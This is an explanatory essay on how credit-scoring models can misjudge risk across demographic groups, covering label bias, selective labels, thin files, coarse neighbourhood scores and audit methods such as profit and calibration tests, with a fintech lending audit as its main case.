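Every estimate so far depends on the lender recording defaults correctly. Corbett-Davies and Goel call systematic error in the recorded outcome "label bias" and consider it perhaps the most serious obstacle to fair prediction. In criminal justice, for instance, an arrest is only a rough sign of a crime. They regard lending as an easier case because a failure to pay is exactly the event the lender wants to predict.

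That seems right for a lender that studies its own loans, but less so for a general credit score. VantageScore 4.0, a widely used US score, predicts whether someone will fall 90 or more days behind on any account within two years. Bakker and colleagues found that the most common delinquencies among young adults were non-medical collections, mostly unpaid phone, television, electricity and gas bills. More than 36% of Black 30-year-olds had one. Delinquencies on credit cards, student loans and car loans were much less common. If members of a group were more likely to leave a phone bill unpaid than a loan, a lender that treated the score as a measure of loan risk would overestimate the group's risk. Whether any group does this is an open question.

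Recorded defaults can also be real but partly caused by the lender's terms. A borrower who pays 30% interest is presumably more likely to fall behind than the same borrower at 15%. If lenders overcharged a group in the past, its repayment record would exaggerate its risk on equal terms. Bakker and colleagues doubt that unequal terms explain much of the repayment gap in their data, because utility and phone contracts have fairly standard terms.

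Label bias is most severe when a lender fits its model to past loan officers' decisions instead of to repayment. Tenev added artificial bias against Hispanic and Latino applicants to the real mortgage decisions, then fitted a model without ethnicity. The model reproduced the bias because the other inputs carried enough information about ethnicity. Rambachan and Roth (2019), in *Bias In, Bias Out?*, prove that when a model sees group membership and predicts past decisions, it treats a group worse the more prejudiced the decision-makers were against that group. The same holds if the modeller assumes that everyone the decision-makers turned away would have had a bad outcome.

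In both situations the lender overestimates the disadvantaged group's risk, and more data of the same kind only makes the model reproduce the mistake more precisely. A calibration check won't reveal the problem if it compares the estimates with the same faulty records.

### Applicants who never got a loan

A lender observes repayment only for the people it lends to, which researchers call the selective labels problem. A model fitted to past loans therefore estimates the default rate among approved applicants with file x, which may be lower than the rate among everyone with that file.

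Suppose loan officers can judge something that isn't in the file, such as how convincingly an applicant explains an old debt. Among applicants with the same file, a third of each group has a 4% risk of default, a third has a 10% risk and a third has a 22% risk, so the true average is 12% for both groups. The officers approve members of group B with risks of up to 15% but, out of prejudice, approve members of group A only up to 8%. The approved borrowers from B then default at a rate of 7% and those from A at 4%.

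An aware model fitted to these loans would underestimate both groups' risk, but it would favour A, the group the officers treated unfairly. Rambachan and Roth call this "bias reversal". They show that it follows whenever decision-makers have useful information from outside the file and hold one group to a stricter standard. They caution that other forms of discrimination, such as stereotyping, may lead to different results.

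The advantage can disappear in a blind model. If the two groups have equal numbers of applicants with this file, the officers approve twice as many from B, and the approved borrowers overall default at 6%. The model then estimates 6% for everyone, which is six points too low for both groups. If the other inputs reveal who belongs to group A, the reversal returns. Rambachan and Roth show that if the inputs reveal this only in part, more prejudice in the data can move the gap between the groups in either direction.

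An empirical test of the theory used data on police searches in New York and a model that could see race. As the simulated bias against Black pedestrians increased, a model fitted to the search results placed fewer of them in the riskier half. This supports the theory, but research using credit data has yet to establish how large the effect is in lending, or whether it persists when the model cannot see race.

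A fully automated lender has no officers with private impressions, so if its old model approved people using only x, and their decision to accept a loan didn't depend on hidden risk, the borrowers with an approved file are representative of all applicants with that file. The problem is the files that the old model always rejected. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (2024) explains that tree-based models, which many lenders use, cannot extrapolate beyond the range of inputs found among accepted applicants. If the lender has only accepted people with debts of up to 50% of their income, such a model may treat an applicant at 90% much like one at 50%. It would probably underestimate that applicant's risk, which would benefit a group with many such applicants.

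*AI-BAAM* (2025), a study of small-business lending in Malaysia, also warns that training only on approved applicants can lead a lender to underestimate its portfolio's risk. The researchers scored the rejected applicants, found none to be low-risk, and took this as encouraging. But nobody knows whether those applicants would have repaid, so the result shows only that the model's scores were consistent with the original underwriters' decisions. To check the scores, the lender would need repayment outcomes for some of the people it normally turns away, not just more data on approved loans.

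### Small groups and changing conditions

Even if credit files reveal a borrower's group perfectly, a lender that has seen few borrowers from that group can only estimate its risk roughly. With 50 past borrowers from a group whose true default rate is 14%, the observed rate will typically be about five percentage points too high or too low, compared with about half a point with 5,000 borrowers.

Modellers often reduce this noise by pulling estimates for rare files towards those for common ones. If the pull equals adding 450 loans from a majority that defaults at 9%, the model estimates a 9.5% default rate for the 50 borrowers even if exactly 14% of them defaulted. With 5,000 borrowers and the same 14% default rate, the estimate is 13.6%. This kind of underfitting underestimates the risk of a small group that is riskier than the majority and overestimates the risk of a safer one. Data on more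 loans to the small group would correct it.

*Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2019) warns that when samples for some groups are very small, predictions are more accurate for the majority than for those groups. This need not happen if group membership doesn't help predict risk beyond the other information in the applicant's file. Corbett-Davies and Goel observe that a lender could then fit its model using only data on white men, if it had enough, and apply it to everyone.

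In *How Costly is Noise?*, Blattner and Nelson (2021) trace most of the extra noise in minorities' credit scores to problems in the credit reports themselves, such as thin files, and not to underfitting or the exclusion of protected attributes. They also tried models tuned to minority and low-income borrowers, but these made little difference, according to Stanford HAI. These results still leave room for substantial miscalibration, because accuracy is a poor guide to calibration. In the 14% and 9% example, a four-point error for a fifth of applicants hardly changed the mean squared error.

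A model that was once right on average can also become wrong as the population changes. If group A's share of applicants rises from 20% to 50%, the old model still estimates everyone's risk at 10%, and the lender underestimates the risk of its whole portfolio by 1.5 points. Refitting the model raises the estimate to 11.5%, which corrects the average but leaves both groups misjudged. The underestimate of A's risk shrinks from four points to 2.5, while the overestimate of B's risk grows from one point to 2.5, although nobody's behaviour has changed.

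The groups' own risks can change too. If a recession raised A's default rate to 18% and left B's at 9%, the old estimate of 10% would be eight points too low for A. The direction of the error depends on which group's circumstances changed and how. More data on loans from before the recession would not correct the error, and recent data arrive slowly because a lender has to wait three years to see the full outcome of a three-year loan.

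Some evidence suggests that economic stress affects credit scoring models differently. Prosperity Now's *Credit Models Rank Risk Similarly but Differ in How Risk Is Segmented* describes an analysis of about 44.7 million mortgages in which the leading scores ranked borrowers consistently but differed in calibration and in behaviour under stress. The difference under stress would create a gap between groups only if the stress also changed the groups' risks by different amounts, or if one group had more of the credit files that the model gets wrong.

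## Can a score be right on average for every group and still redline?

A score can be right on average for every group and still redline, because calibration within groups only requires that people in each group with the same score default at the rate it predicts. The score does not have to separate good borrowers from bad. In Corbett-Davies and Goel's example, a bank can turn away Black applicants by scoring everyone on zip code alone. This works if Black and white applicants from the same zip code default at similar rates and Black applicants tend to live where default rates are high. The scores then have none of the group-level errors that Coots and colleagues found, yet the bank can use them to refuse nearly all Black applicants, including creditworthy ones.

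### Scoring by neighbourhood

Suppose a lender has a 10% cutoff for default risk in a city with two neighbourhoods. In North, half the applicants have a 5% risk of default and half have a 35% risk, for an average of 20%. In South, every applicant has a 5% risk. Within each neighbourhood, minority and majority applicants have the same mix of risks, but 80% of minority applicants live in North, compared with 20% of majority applicants.

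| | Minority | Majority |
|---|---|---|
| Average neighbourhood score | 17% | 8% |
| Actual default rate if all got loans | 17% | 8% |
| Approved using neighbourhood scores | 20% | 80% |
| Approved using individual risk | 60% | 90% |
| Share of creditworthy applicants refused under neighbourhood scores | 67% | 11% |

The neighbourhood score gives everyone in North a 20% risk of default and everyone in South a 5% risk, and in each neighbourhood both groups default at exactly those rates. But the lender refuses everyone in North, including the half whose risk is only 5%. This leaves a gap of 60 percentage points between the groups' approval rates. Scoring individuals would cut the gap to 30 points, which reflect a real difference in risk. The other 30 points arise because the lender doesn't assess applicants individually.

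This failure reduces the lender's profit. A 10% cutoff suits a lender that earns about 11 cents per dollar on a repaid loan and loses the whole dollar on a default. Lending to applicants with a 5% risk would have earned such a lender 5.6 cents per dollar on average. Corbett-Davies and Goel therefore classify the strategy as taste-based discrimination, in Becker's broad sense. A lender that had left out income and credit history through carelessness would forgo the same profit but might never notice. Judged by neighbourhood alone, loans in North lose 11 cents per dollar on average, so refusing them appears to save money.

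If the lender adjusted its interest rates instead of refusing applicants, the problem would be even harder to see. Under the one-year pricing rule with an 8% target, every borrower in North would pay 35% interest. The accurate rates are 13.7% for those with a 5% risk and 66.2% for those with a 35% risk, so lower-risk borrowers would subsidise higher-risk ones. The lender would still earn 8% on both minority and majority loans, so comparing profits between the groups would not reveal the problem.

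### When a coarse score helps

Averaging risk across people can also help a group. With a 25% cutoff, the lender would approve everyone in North and therefore all minority applicants, rather than the 60% of them it would approve using individual risk. Applicants with a 5% risk would get loans either way, but those with a 35% risk would get loans that a better-informed lender would refuse.

Corbett-Davies and Goel show this effect using data on criminal defendants in Broward County, Florida. They estimated each defendant's risk of rearrest for a violent offence and imagined a court that detains anyone above 25%. They then made the scores of Black defendants steadily coarser by grouping low-risk and high-risk people and giving everyone in a group its average score. Because the overall rearrest rate for Black defendants was about 21%, this moved people below the cutoff, and the court detained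 fewer Black defendants.

Among defendants who would not reoffend, the original scores had wrongly flagged more Black than white people. Coarsening the scores eventually closed this gap, but by then they were barely better than random, so the court was no longer reliably detaining the riskiest people. Given one Black defendant who reoffended and one who didn't, the scores ranked the reoffender as riskier 57% of the time, down from 76%.

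### Thin files

Even a lender that uses all its data can produce coarse scores for some applicants if the data contain less information about them. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025), a paper on discrimination by AI systems, warns that past discrimination and under-representation in lending data may leave some people with noisier or incomplete credit histories. The typical example is a thin file, a credit record with too little history to show much about the borrower.

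A lender that knows a file is thin should rely on it less and rely more on the average for similar applicants. Suppose an applicant's file suggests a 5% risk of default, but similar applicants default at a rate of 20%. If the file is detailed and the lender gives it 80% of the weight, the estimate is 8%, and the applicant gets a loan under a 10% cutoff. If the file is thin and gets only half the weight, the estimate is 12.5%, and the lender refuses. A thin file would help an applicant whose file suggests a 12% risk when similar applicants default at a rate of 6%. With the same weights, the estimate would be 10.8% for a detailed file, just over the cutoff, and 9% for a thin one, which is low enough for a loan.

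Some people have no credit score. In *Technical correction and update to the CFPB's credit invisibles estimate*, Kambara and Luce (2025) estimate that 2.7% of US adults, or about 7 million people, had no credit record in December 2020. Another 9.8% had a record that a standard scoring model could not score. They also corrected a widely quoted estimate of the share of adults with no record in 2010 from 11% to 5.8%, because the earlier data had omitted people whose records held only deferred student loans, collections or closed accounts.

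The Federal Reserve's *Consumer & Community Context* (2025) reports 25 million "thin file" adults without scores, which matches the 9.8%. The label is a little misleading because about six in ten people with unscored records have stale ones, meaning they show no recent activity.

Many more people have a score but a thin file, though how many depends on the definition of "thin." Blattner and Nelson call a file thin if it has fewer than nine lifetime accounts or less than ten years of history. By that definition, 43% of the minority mortgage applicants in their data had thin files, compared with 30% of other applicants.

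### Unequal precision in mortgage lending

Blattner and Nelson used TransUnion credit records from 2009 to 2017, linked to other data on 50 million consumers, to measure how much less informative scores are for some groups. They inferred race and ethnicity from names and addresses, combined all minorities into one group, and defined low income as the bottom quarter of their sample. They tested VantageScore 3.0.

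Because rejected applicants have no mortgage to default on, the researchers looked at other debts. They counted applicants as defaulting if they fell at least 90 days behind on a credit card, car loan or home-equity credit line within two years. This is a rough substitute for mortgage default. Among people who got a mortgage, 42% of those who defaulted on other debts also fell behind on the mortgage, and the measure caught only 35% of those who fell behind on their mortgage.

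Blattner and Nelson measured how often the score ranked an applicant who defaulted as riskier than one who didn't, a measure called the AUC (area under the curve). It was 86.3% for non-minority applicants and 80.5% for minority applicants, and 86.8% for higher-income applicants and 78.7% for low-income ones. The score's R², the share of the variation in default (in log odds) that it explains, was 18% lower for minority applicants and 16% lower for low-income applicants. The racial gap in AUC was 2.5 points instead of 5.8 when they used borrowers' self-reported race, but that check covered only approved mortgages, where they expected a smaller gap.

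Noise can also distort calibration. In a group with noisier scores, low and high scores are more often due to chance, so default rates change less from one score to the next. A lender that assumes a given score means the same risk in every group will tend to overestimate the risk of the noisier group's low scorers and underestimate the risk of its high scorers. Blattner and Nelson's simulations show that noise alone can produce the calibration gaps seen in commercial scores, provided the groups' underlying risks differ. Unequal precision may therefore be one cause of wrong group averages, as well as a separate problem.

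### Poor models or poor files?

A score could be less precise for minority applicants because its formula fits them badly, or because their files contain less useful information. To separate these explanations, Blattner and Nelson trained their own models on the credit reports of about 365,000 applicants. Their best model, which used 219 variables, had a racial gap in ranking accuracy (AUC) of 4.7 points. Fitting a separate model for each group left a gap of 4.8 points, and giving the groups equal weight in training left 4.6. Poor fit therefore explains almost none of the gap.

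The thickness of a credit file, its default history and whether it includes a mortgage account for 46% of the racial gap in the score's accuracy and 53% of the income gap. VantageScore's AUC was 72% for people with one or two accounts and 85% for those with 10 to 14, and minority applicants were about twice as likely as others to have only one or two. The AUC was also lower for people who had previously fallen 90 or more days behind, at 72% compared with 82% for those with clean records. Among minority applicants, 53% had fallen that far behind, compared with 32% of others.

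Most of the remaining gap is among people with clean records, for whom the score has to predict a first default. Adding data on payday loans did not reduce this gap. Blattner and Nelson suggest that minority and low-income workers may have less stable earnings, which would make default harder to predict from any credit history. Their evidence is only suggestive, and they leave open whether other data, such as bank transactions, would help.

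### What equal precision would change

Blattner and Nelson next built a model of mortgage lending to estimate how much harm the noise does. For this they needed to know how much lenders can tell about applicants, which they worked out partly from defaults among borderline borrowers. Under the Community Reinvestment Act, US regulators periodically examine how well banks serve poorer areas, and banks lend more in those areas just before an exam. Defaults on the extra loans show how risky the borderline borrowers are.

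If lenders had no useful information, borderline borrowers would default no more often than anyone else. But 6.9% of borderline minority borrowers defaulted, compared with 5.5% of minority borrowers overall. For non-minority borrowers, the rates were 6.3% and 4.2%. From these figures and the relationship between scores and defaults, the researchers estimated that the standard deviation of the noise in scores was 2.2 times as large for minority applicants as for others.

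They then simulated a market in which scores were as precise for the disadvantaged groups as for everyone else. In the table below, a rejection is wrongful if a lender that knew the applicant's exact probability of default would have approved the loan, and an approval is wrongful if that lender would have refused it.

| | Minority, actual precision | Minority, equal precision | Low-income, actual precision | Low-income, equal precision |
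|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval rate | 37.4% | 45.4% | 35.7% | 36.5% |
| Gap with comparison group | 17.1 points | 9.1 points | 17.8 points | 17.0 points |
| Wrongful rejection rate | 9.7% | 6.0% | 6.2% | 8.6% |
| Wrongful approval rate | 14.1% | 5.1% | 9.9% | 5.5% |

Equal precision would close nearly half of the racial gap in approvals but less than a twentieth of the income gap. The paper's abstract reports a reduction of about half for "disadvantaged groups", but for approval rates this is true only of minority applicants. Better scores would identify many low-income applicants whom lenders now approve by mistake, and the wrongful rejection rate for this group would rise. The low-income estimates are also less reliable, because the exams had a weaker measured effect on lending to that group.

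In another simulation, the lender uses only the credit score, much as in the neighbourhood example. The approval rate for minority applicants stays at 37.4%, but the wrongful rejection rate rises from 9.7% to 14.0% and the wrongful approval rate falls from 14.1% to 9.8%. An auditor who tracked only that group's approval rate would not see that more good borrowers were being rejected.

I would treat these results as rough estimates.

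The simulated lender adjusts for known differences between groups in average risk and precision, which a real lender cannot openly do with race. The model also covers only approvals, not interest rates.

### Would a better model help?

Albanesi and Vamossy (2024), in *Credit Scores*, are more optimistic about what a better formula could do. They trained a machine-learning model on 79 credit-report variables, using Experian records for a representative panel of a million US households. Like conventional scores, the model predicts whether a consumer will be 90 or more days late on a payment within two years. They then ranked consumers by the model's predictions and by a widely used credit score, and divided both rankings into the industry's five risk categories, from deep subprime to super prime.

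The two rankings put 41% of consumers in different categories. The share was 70% among those the score classed as near prime, 47% among subprime consumers and 26% among super prime ones. Albanesi and Vamossy count every disagreement as an error in the score, which assumes that their model is right, but later defaults largely support them. On average, 22% of near-prime consumers defaulted, but the rate was 35% among those the model moved down to subprime and 7% among those it moved up to prime. Like North, the near-prime category therefore puts people of very different risk under one label.

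Both research teams found that machine learning ranked borrowers more accurately than the conventional score in every group. They disagree about how much it narrows the gaps between groups.

| Gap in AUC between the group and its comparison group | Conventional score | Machine-learning model |
|---|---|---|
| Minority, Blattner and Nelson | 5.5 points | 4.7 points |
| Minority, Albanesi and Vamossy | 6.2 points | 2.9 points |
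| Low-income, Blattner and Nelson | 8.6 points | 7.7 points |
| Low-income, Albanesi and Vamossy | 13.2 points | 5.3 points |

Albanesi and Vamossy attribute their larger improvement to their model's better handling of thin files and past defaults. They calculated that if minority consumers had the same share of thin files as other consumers, the AUC for that group would rise by 1.9 points under the conventional score but only 0.4 points under their model. Conventional scores may also penalise short histories too heavily. Length of credit history has a 15% weight in the FICO score but accounts for only 8% of the variation in their model's rankings.

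Differences in the data may explain some of the conflict. Blattner and Nelson studied mortgage applicants and inferred each person's race or ethnicity. Albanesi and Vamossy's main sample covers consumers in general, and they classified people as minority if they lived in a zip code that was more than half Black or Hispanic. In that sample, minority consumers rose by about one percentile when the model replaced the score. In a smaller sample of mortgage borrowers whose race was on record, they fell by about one percentile relative to other borrowers. A better model can probably recover information that conventional scores leave unused, but the benefit to minority mortgage borrowers is much less certain.

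No model can recover a repayment history that doesn't exist, so some reformers want lenders to use alternative data. Blattner and Nelson warn that thin files could perpetuate themselves, a process they call "credit score hysteresis". Someone refused a loan because of a thin file can't build the record that would make the next estimate more precise. Likewise, a lender that refuses everyone in North will never learn that half of them would have repaid 95% of the time.

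## How can such errors be detected, and what did an audit of a fintech lender find?

Approval rates and prices are the easiest evidence to collect, but an auditor can't tell from them alone whether a gap between groups reflects a difference in risk. The other four tests in the table also use repayment records. For every test, the auditor has to know or estimate each borrower's group.

| Test | What the auditor compares | Data on each borrower | Main weakness |
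|---|---|---|---|
| Adverse impact ratio | Approval rates or prices | Decisions | Ignores risk |
| Default test | Default rates of approved borrowers | Repayment | Rates can differ under one accurate cutoff |
| Calibration check | Estimated and actual default rates | The lender's score, repayment | Misses coarse scores |
| Risk-adjusted regression | Decisions about people of equal risk | The whole file, decisions, repayment | Depends on the auditor's own risk model |
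| Profit test | Returns on each group's loans | Repayment in dollars | Misses refusals and some coarse pricing |

### Default rates and inframarginality

The default test, which comes from Becker, compares how often borrowers in different groups default. A lender that holds one group to a stricter standard approves only that group's safest applicants, so the group's borrowers should default less often than others.

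Jung and colleagues show how comparing default rates can mislead. In their invented example, white applicants have either a 95% or a 50% chance of repaying, and Black applicants have either a 99% or a 50% chance. If a lender approves everyone with at least a 90% chance, 5% of its white borrowers and 1% of its Black borrowers will default. The test would suggest that the lender set a higher standard for Black applicants, although it used the same cutoff for everyone.

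Economists call this problem inframarginality. The cutoff matters to applicants at the margin, who are barely safe enough to get a loan, but the default rate is an average over everyone the lender approved.

The same problem can hide a real double standard. Suppose a lender approves men with a risk of up to 15% but women only up to 10%. If 80% of the approved men have a 2% risk and the rest have a 12% risk, 4% of the approved men default. If all the approved women have a 7% risk, they default more often than the men, so the lender appears to favour women, even though it refuses women with a 12% risk and approves men with the same risk.

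Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2016), in *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination*, examined 4.5 million police stops in North Carolina and found that inframarginality can make outcome tests misleading in practice. They proposed estimating each group's cutoff and its distribution of risk together. Jung and colleagues object that the answer then depends partly on the assumed form of the model. Another solution is to look only at borderline borrowers, as Blattner and Nelson did with the loans that banks made just before an exam, but few lenders offer such a natural experiment.

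Gaebler and Goel (2024), in *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination*, suggest the simpler remedy of combining the default test with a comparison of approval rates. They imagine a lender that applies the same cutoff to two groups, whose borrowers repay 71% and 64% of the time. The default test alone would suggest that the lender was stricter with the first group. But the lender also approves that group more often, which a stricter standard would not produce. Gaebler and Goel therefore infer discrimination only when a group has both a lower approval rate and a higher repayment rate.

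They prove that this combined test gives the right answer if one group's share of applicants steadily rises, or steadily falls, as the chance of repayment increases. Suppose women are the safer group. Under a common cutoff, the lender would approve them at least as often as men, so a lower approval rate shows that women face a stricter cutoff. If women are the riskier group, those approved under a common cutoff would repay no more often than approved men, so a higher repayment rate shows that women face a stricter cutoff. An auditor who requires both signs doesn't need to know which group is safer.

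The condition can fail when lenders find it easier to separate good risks from bad in one group. Gaebler and Goel give an example in which a single cutoff leads to a 38% approval rate and a 67% repayment rate in one group, and a 50% approval rate and a 62% repayment rate in the other. The combined test would wrongly report discrimination against the first group. They found that the condition held approximately in data on law students, criminal defendants, police stops and applicants to an online lending platform. But they mention redlining, in which lenders ignored signs of individual creditworthiness, as a case where it might not hold. The combined test is probably better at finding double standards than at finding coarse scores.

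### The dispute over mortgage defaults

Economists argued over the default test in the 1990s, after Berkovec, Canner and colleagues (1996) used it to look for prejudice in FHA mortgage lending. Berkovec and colleagues found that Black borrowers defaulted more often than white borrowers. They concluded, with some qualifications, that the data did not support a finding of widespread prejudice.

Yinger, in *Why Default Rates Cannot Shed Light on Mortgage Discrimination*, objected that lenders can't observe everything that affects default, such as whether relatives would help with a missed payment. Suppose a prejudiced lender requires Black applicants to look three percentage points safer on paper than white applicants. If hidden disadvantages make Black borrowers five points riskier than they look, they will still default two points more often, and the default rates won't reveal the stricter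 standard. Brueckner (1996), in *Default Rates and Mortgage Discrimination*, showed with a formal model that a stricter standard lowers the Black default rate while hidden disadvantages raise it. A higher Black default rate is therefore equally consistent with prejudice and with its absence.

Yinger also pointed out that the studies counted foreclosures, not missed payments. If lenders foreclosed more quickly on minority borrowers, the figures would exaggerate how often those borrowers defaulted. Other evidence from the time gave little support to this possibility, since lenders tended to give minority borrowers more time before foreclosing. Finally, Yinger objected that lenders care about returns, which depend on how much they lose in each default as well as on how many defaults there are.

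Ross, Galster and Yinger (1996) argue in *Rejoinder to Berkovec, Canner, Gabriel, and Hannan* that better data would not fix the default test. If researchers controlled for everything the lender knew, they would be comparing approved borrowers with identical files. Holding a group to a stricter standard changes which files get approved, but not how often people with a given file default, so the expected sign of discrimination would disappear.

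Berkovec and colleagues replied in *Response to Critiques of “Mortgage Discrimination and FHA Loan Performance”* (1996) that these concerns did not invalidate the use of loan performance data, though such studies might not settle every question. Yezer (1996) left flaws in the study to future research because there was little hard evidence about how much they mattered. Brueckner thought the critics' arguments were valid but added that the original study had acknowledged many of them.

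The critics have the better case on whether lenders are prejudiced, but algorithmic redlining concerns errors in estimating risk. If Black borrowers default more often than white borrowers with identical files, a race-blind model underestimates Black borrowers' risk. An auditor of such a model wants to measure that hidden difference, even though it makes tests for prejudice unreliable.

R Street Institute's *HUD’s Implementation of the Fair Housing Act’s Disparate Impact Standard* (2019) argued that lenders should have a valid defence against disparate impact complaints if a protected group's default rate, adjusted for risk factors, was not significantly lower than other borrowers'. This comparison could catch a model that overestimates a group's risk. But if Ross and colleagues are right, it could miss a lender that rejected applications from the group that it would have approved from anyone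 else.

### Comparing people of equal risk

A calibration check tests for miscalibration directly by comparing each group's scores with its actual default rates. In the earlier example of 1,000 identical files, the score was 10%, but the default rates were 14% in group A and 9% in group B. However, the check requires the lender to share its scores, and a lender that scores everyone by neighbourhood can pass.

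With risk-adjusted regression, the method that Jung and colleagues used on the New York police stops, the auditor doesn't need the lender's score. The auditor estimates each person's risk, μ, from the file and group membership, and then fits

log odds of approval = g(μ) + θ × group,

where g is a flexible function of risk. If θ is zero, people of equal risk have equal chances of approval in both groups. If θ is −0.7, members of the group have about half the odds of approval of other people with the same risk.

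An auditor who left the group out of μ would repeat a blind lender's mistake and find nothing wrong.

To test the method, Jung and colleagues simulated ten million police stops using patterns from the New York data. They made the chance of a frisk (a pat-down for weapons) depend on the recorded circumstances of the stop but not on race. Even so, the odds of being frisked were 1.6 times as high for Black pedestrians, and 1.7 times as high for Hispanic pedestrians, as for white pedestrians with the same risk of carrying a weapon. An ordinary regression that controlled for all the circumstances found almost no gap. The risk-adjusted regression, using a sample of 100,000 stops, came very close to the true figures. The simulated police were much like a lender with a facially neutral model, since they ignored race but responded to circumstances in ways that risk did not justify.

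The method can still mislead if decision-makers act on information that the auditor can't see, because approved borrowers may then be safer than refused applicants with the same file. Jung and colleagues address this by assuming a hidden factor and varying how common it is and how strongly it affects decisions and outcomes. If only an implausibly strong factor could remove the gap, the auditor can be more confident in the gap. The problem is smaller for an automated lender that shares all its inputs with the auditor.

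These methods may not reveal that a lender is ignoring useful information about everyone. An auditor can check for this by comparing the lender's decisions with the best ones the available data would allow. Grossman, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Reconciling Legal and Empirical Conceptions of Disparate Impact*, did this for about 1.5 million police stops in California in 2022. They found alternative rules under which police would have recovered more contraband with fewer searches and smaller racial gaps. In lending, the same approach could expose a bank that scores applicants by zip code alone.

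### Becker's profit test

Becker also proposed comparing profits. If a lender adjusts its interest rates correctly for risk, it expects the same return on every loan, so average returns should be the same across groups even when their default rates differ. The profit test therefore avoids inframarginality. Under the one-year pricing rule, for example, a group whose members all have a 20% risk defaults four times as often as one whose members all have a 5% risk, but the lender earns 8% on both.

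In the example of 1,000 identical files, everyone pays 20%. For each dollar lent, the lender gets back

group A: 0.86 × 1.20 = $1.032

group B: 0.91 × 1.20 = $1.092.

The lender earns 3.2% on group A and 9.2% on group B, although its target was 8% on both. An auditor could find the gap without seeing any scores or credit files. *A Profit-Based Measure of Lending Discrimination* (Coots, Bartlett and colleagues), a separate version of the fintech audit, presents this as a key advantage of the test.

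Equal profits don't prove that the prices were fair, as the neighbourhood example showed. Errors can also cancel out within a group, for instance if a lender overcharges younger women and undercharges older ones.

Profits can differ between groups for reasons other than errors in estimating risk. For example, a lender might charge more to people who are less likely to shop around. Coots and colleagues don't regard this as a false alarm, because US courts have accepted only creditworthiness as a justification for unequal terms. They do think a false alarm is possible if the lender is risk-averse and wants a higher return on riskier loans, because groups with different risks would then produce different profits even if every estimate was right.

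For loans that borrowers repay in instalments, the usual measure of profit is the internal rate of return (IRR), the annual rate at which the repayments, discounted to the start, equal the sum lent. Suppose a group borrows $100 and owes $42 a year for three years. If everyone pays, the lender earns 12.5%. If defaults reduce the payments to $41, $39 and $36, the IRR is about 8%, because

41/1.08 + 39/1.08² + 36/1.08³ ≈ 100.

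### What the audit found

Coots and colleagues applied the profit test to 79,251 three-year loans that the fintech platform made in 2019. For each loan, they had the monthly repayments and the platform's target return. They also had 125,345 applications for three-year loans from 2021 to 2023, including those the platform refused and those where the applicant turned down the offer. Both datasets included every input to the platform's risk model. The platform estimated each person's race with a method called BISG and their gender from their first name.

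The researchers pooled each group's repayments and calculated one IRR for the whole portfolio.

| Group | Share of loans | Average interest rate (APR) | Default rate | IRR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 48.0% | 19.4% | 10.7% | 8.3–8.8% |
| Hispanic | 18.9% | 20.3% | 12.4% | 8.3–8.8% |
| Asian | 6.1% | 19.1% | 10.6% | 8.3–8.8% |
| Black | 10.4% | 20.2% | 13.4% | 7.7% |
| Men | 43.4% | 19.7% | 11.8% | 8.3% |
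| Women | 39.6% | 19.6% | 10.5% | 9.1% |

The table gives a range for White, Hispanic and Asian borrowers because their returns were similar. It leaves out two small groups and the borrowers whose race (14.6%) or gender (17.0%) the platform couldn't estimate.

Relative to default risk, the platform priced loans favourably for Black borrowers and unfavourably for women. An auditor who looked only at prices would have concluded the opposite. Black borrowers paid 0.8 percentage points more than White borrowers, but they defaulted so much more often that the platform earned less on their loans. They also paid about the same rate as Hispanic borrowers, who defaulted less. Women paid only 0.1 points less than men, although they defaulted 1.3 points less often.

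These gaps are small for any one borrower. The platform's IRR was 0.8 points higher on women's loans than on men's. On a three-year, $9,400 loan, a 0.8-point difference in the interest rate comes to about $4 a month.

The pattern held when the researchers averaged the IRRs of individual loans instead of pooling the repayments. It also held within racial groups, where men's loans earned less than women's.

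### Could something other than bad estimates explain the gaps?

Risk aversion does not explain why the platform's loans to Black borrowers and men were less profitable. The platform seeks higher returns on riskier loans, so it might have accepted lower returns from these groups if they were safer than other borrowers. But both were among the groups with the highest target returns, and the platform lost a larger share of the money it lent them. Correct pricing would have made their loans slightly more profitable than other people's.

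The average targets were all between about 6.7% and 6.8%. Assuming the target and the IRR measure the same thing, the platform earned more than its target on every group. Black borrowers' prices were therefore favourable compared with other borrowers', but not necessarily low for their risk.

One possible reason for the high returns is that the loans ran through the COVID-19 pandemic. The last of these three-year loans fell due in 2022, and government relief may have kept some borrowers from defaulting. Coots and colleagues do not discuss the pandemic. If relief or job losses affected groups differently, part of the profit gap could reflect events that no lender could have predicted in 2019, though it is unclear whether they would have widened or narrowed the gap. Checking this would require repeating the audit with loans from other years, because the later applications have no repayment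 records.

Another possibility is that men and Black borrowers were better at shopping around. If they accepted only the cheapest offers, their loans would earn less even if the platform's offers were fair on average. To test this, the researchers fitted a regression that predicted a loan's IRR from its size, its interest rate and the borrower's risk as estimated by an aware model. They applied it to the later applicants, assuming every approved applicant had accepted the loan they first asked for. Profits were still lower on Black applicants and on men.

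This simulation involves some guesswork because the regression had to predict profits on loans rather different from those it was fitted to. Borrowers in the later data accepted an average rate of 25.4%, compared with 19.6% in 2019. The acceptance rates give a simpler check. Black applicants accepted 16.4% of the platform's offers and White applicants 13.4%, the reverse of what we would expect if Black applicants were choosier. Men accepted 13.8% of offers and women 15.4%, so shopping is a more plausible explanation for part of the gender gap.

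The remaining explanation is miscalibration, which Coots and colleagues tested with their blind substitute for the platform's risk model. They divided the loans into five parts and predicted the defaults in each part using a model fitted to the other four. The estimates were close to the actual default rates for White, Hispanic and Asian borrowers and for men. They were clearly too low for Black borrowers and slightly too high for women, which matches the direction of the profit gaps.

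The researchers fitted the rebuilt model to the outcomes of the 2019 loans, which the platform could not have known when it set the prices. The rebuilt model is good evidence of the errors that come from leaving out race and gender, but it can't show whether the platform's own model was also out of date or badly fitted.

Another check compared borrowers whom the platform charged the same interest rate. The platform charges more when it estimates a higher risk, so these borrowers should have had roughly the same score. Among them, Black borrowers defaulted more often than White borrowers, and women slightly less often than men. This strongly suggests that the platform's own model made similar errors, and regulators could run the same check on other lenders without seeing their models. The check only approximates a calibration test, because the platform sets prices based on expected losses,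 not the chance of default. A group that tended to default late, after repaying most of the loan, could default more often at the same interest rate without costing the lender more. The profit results make this explanation unlikely here, since they account for the timing of payments.

### Estimating race from names and addresses

The auditors had to rely on estimates of race because the platform could not legally record it. Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG) combines census data on surnames and neighbourhoods:

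P(race | surname, area) ∝ P(race | surname) × P(area | race).

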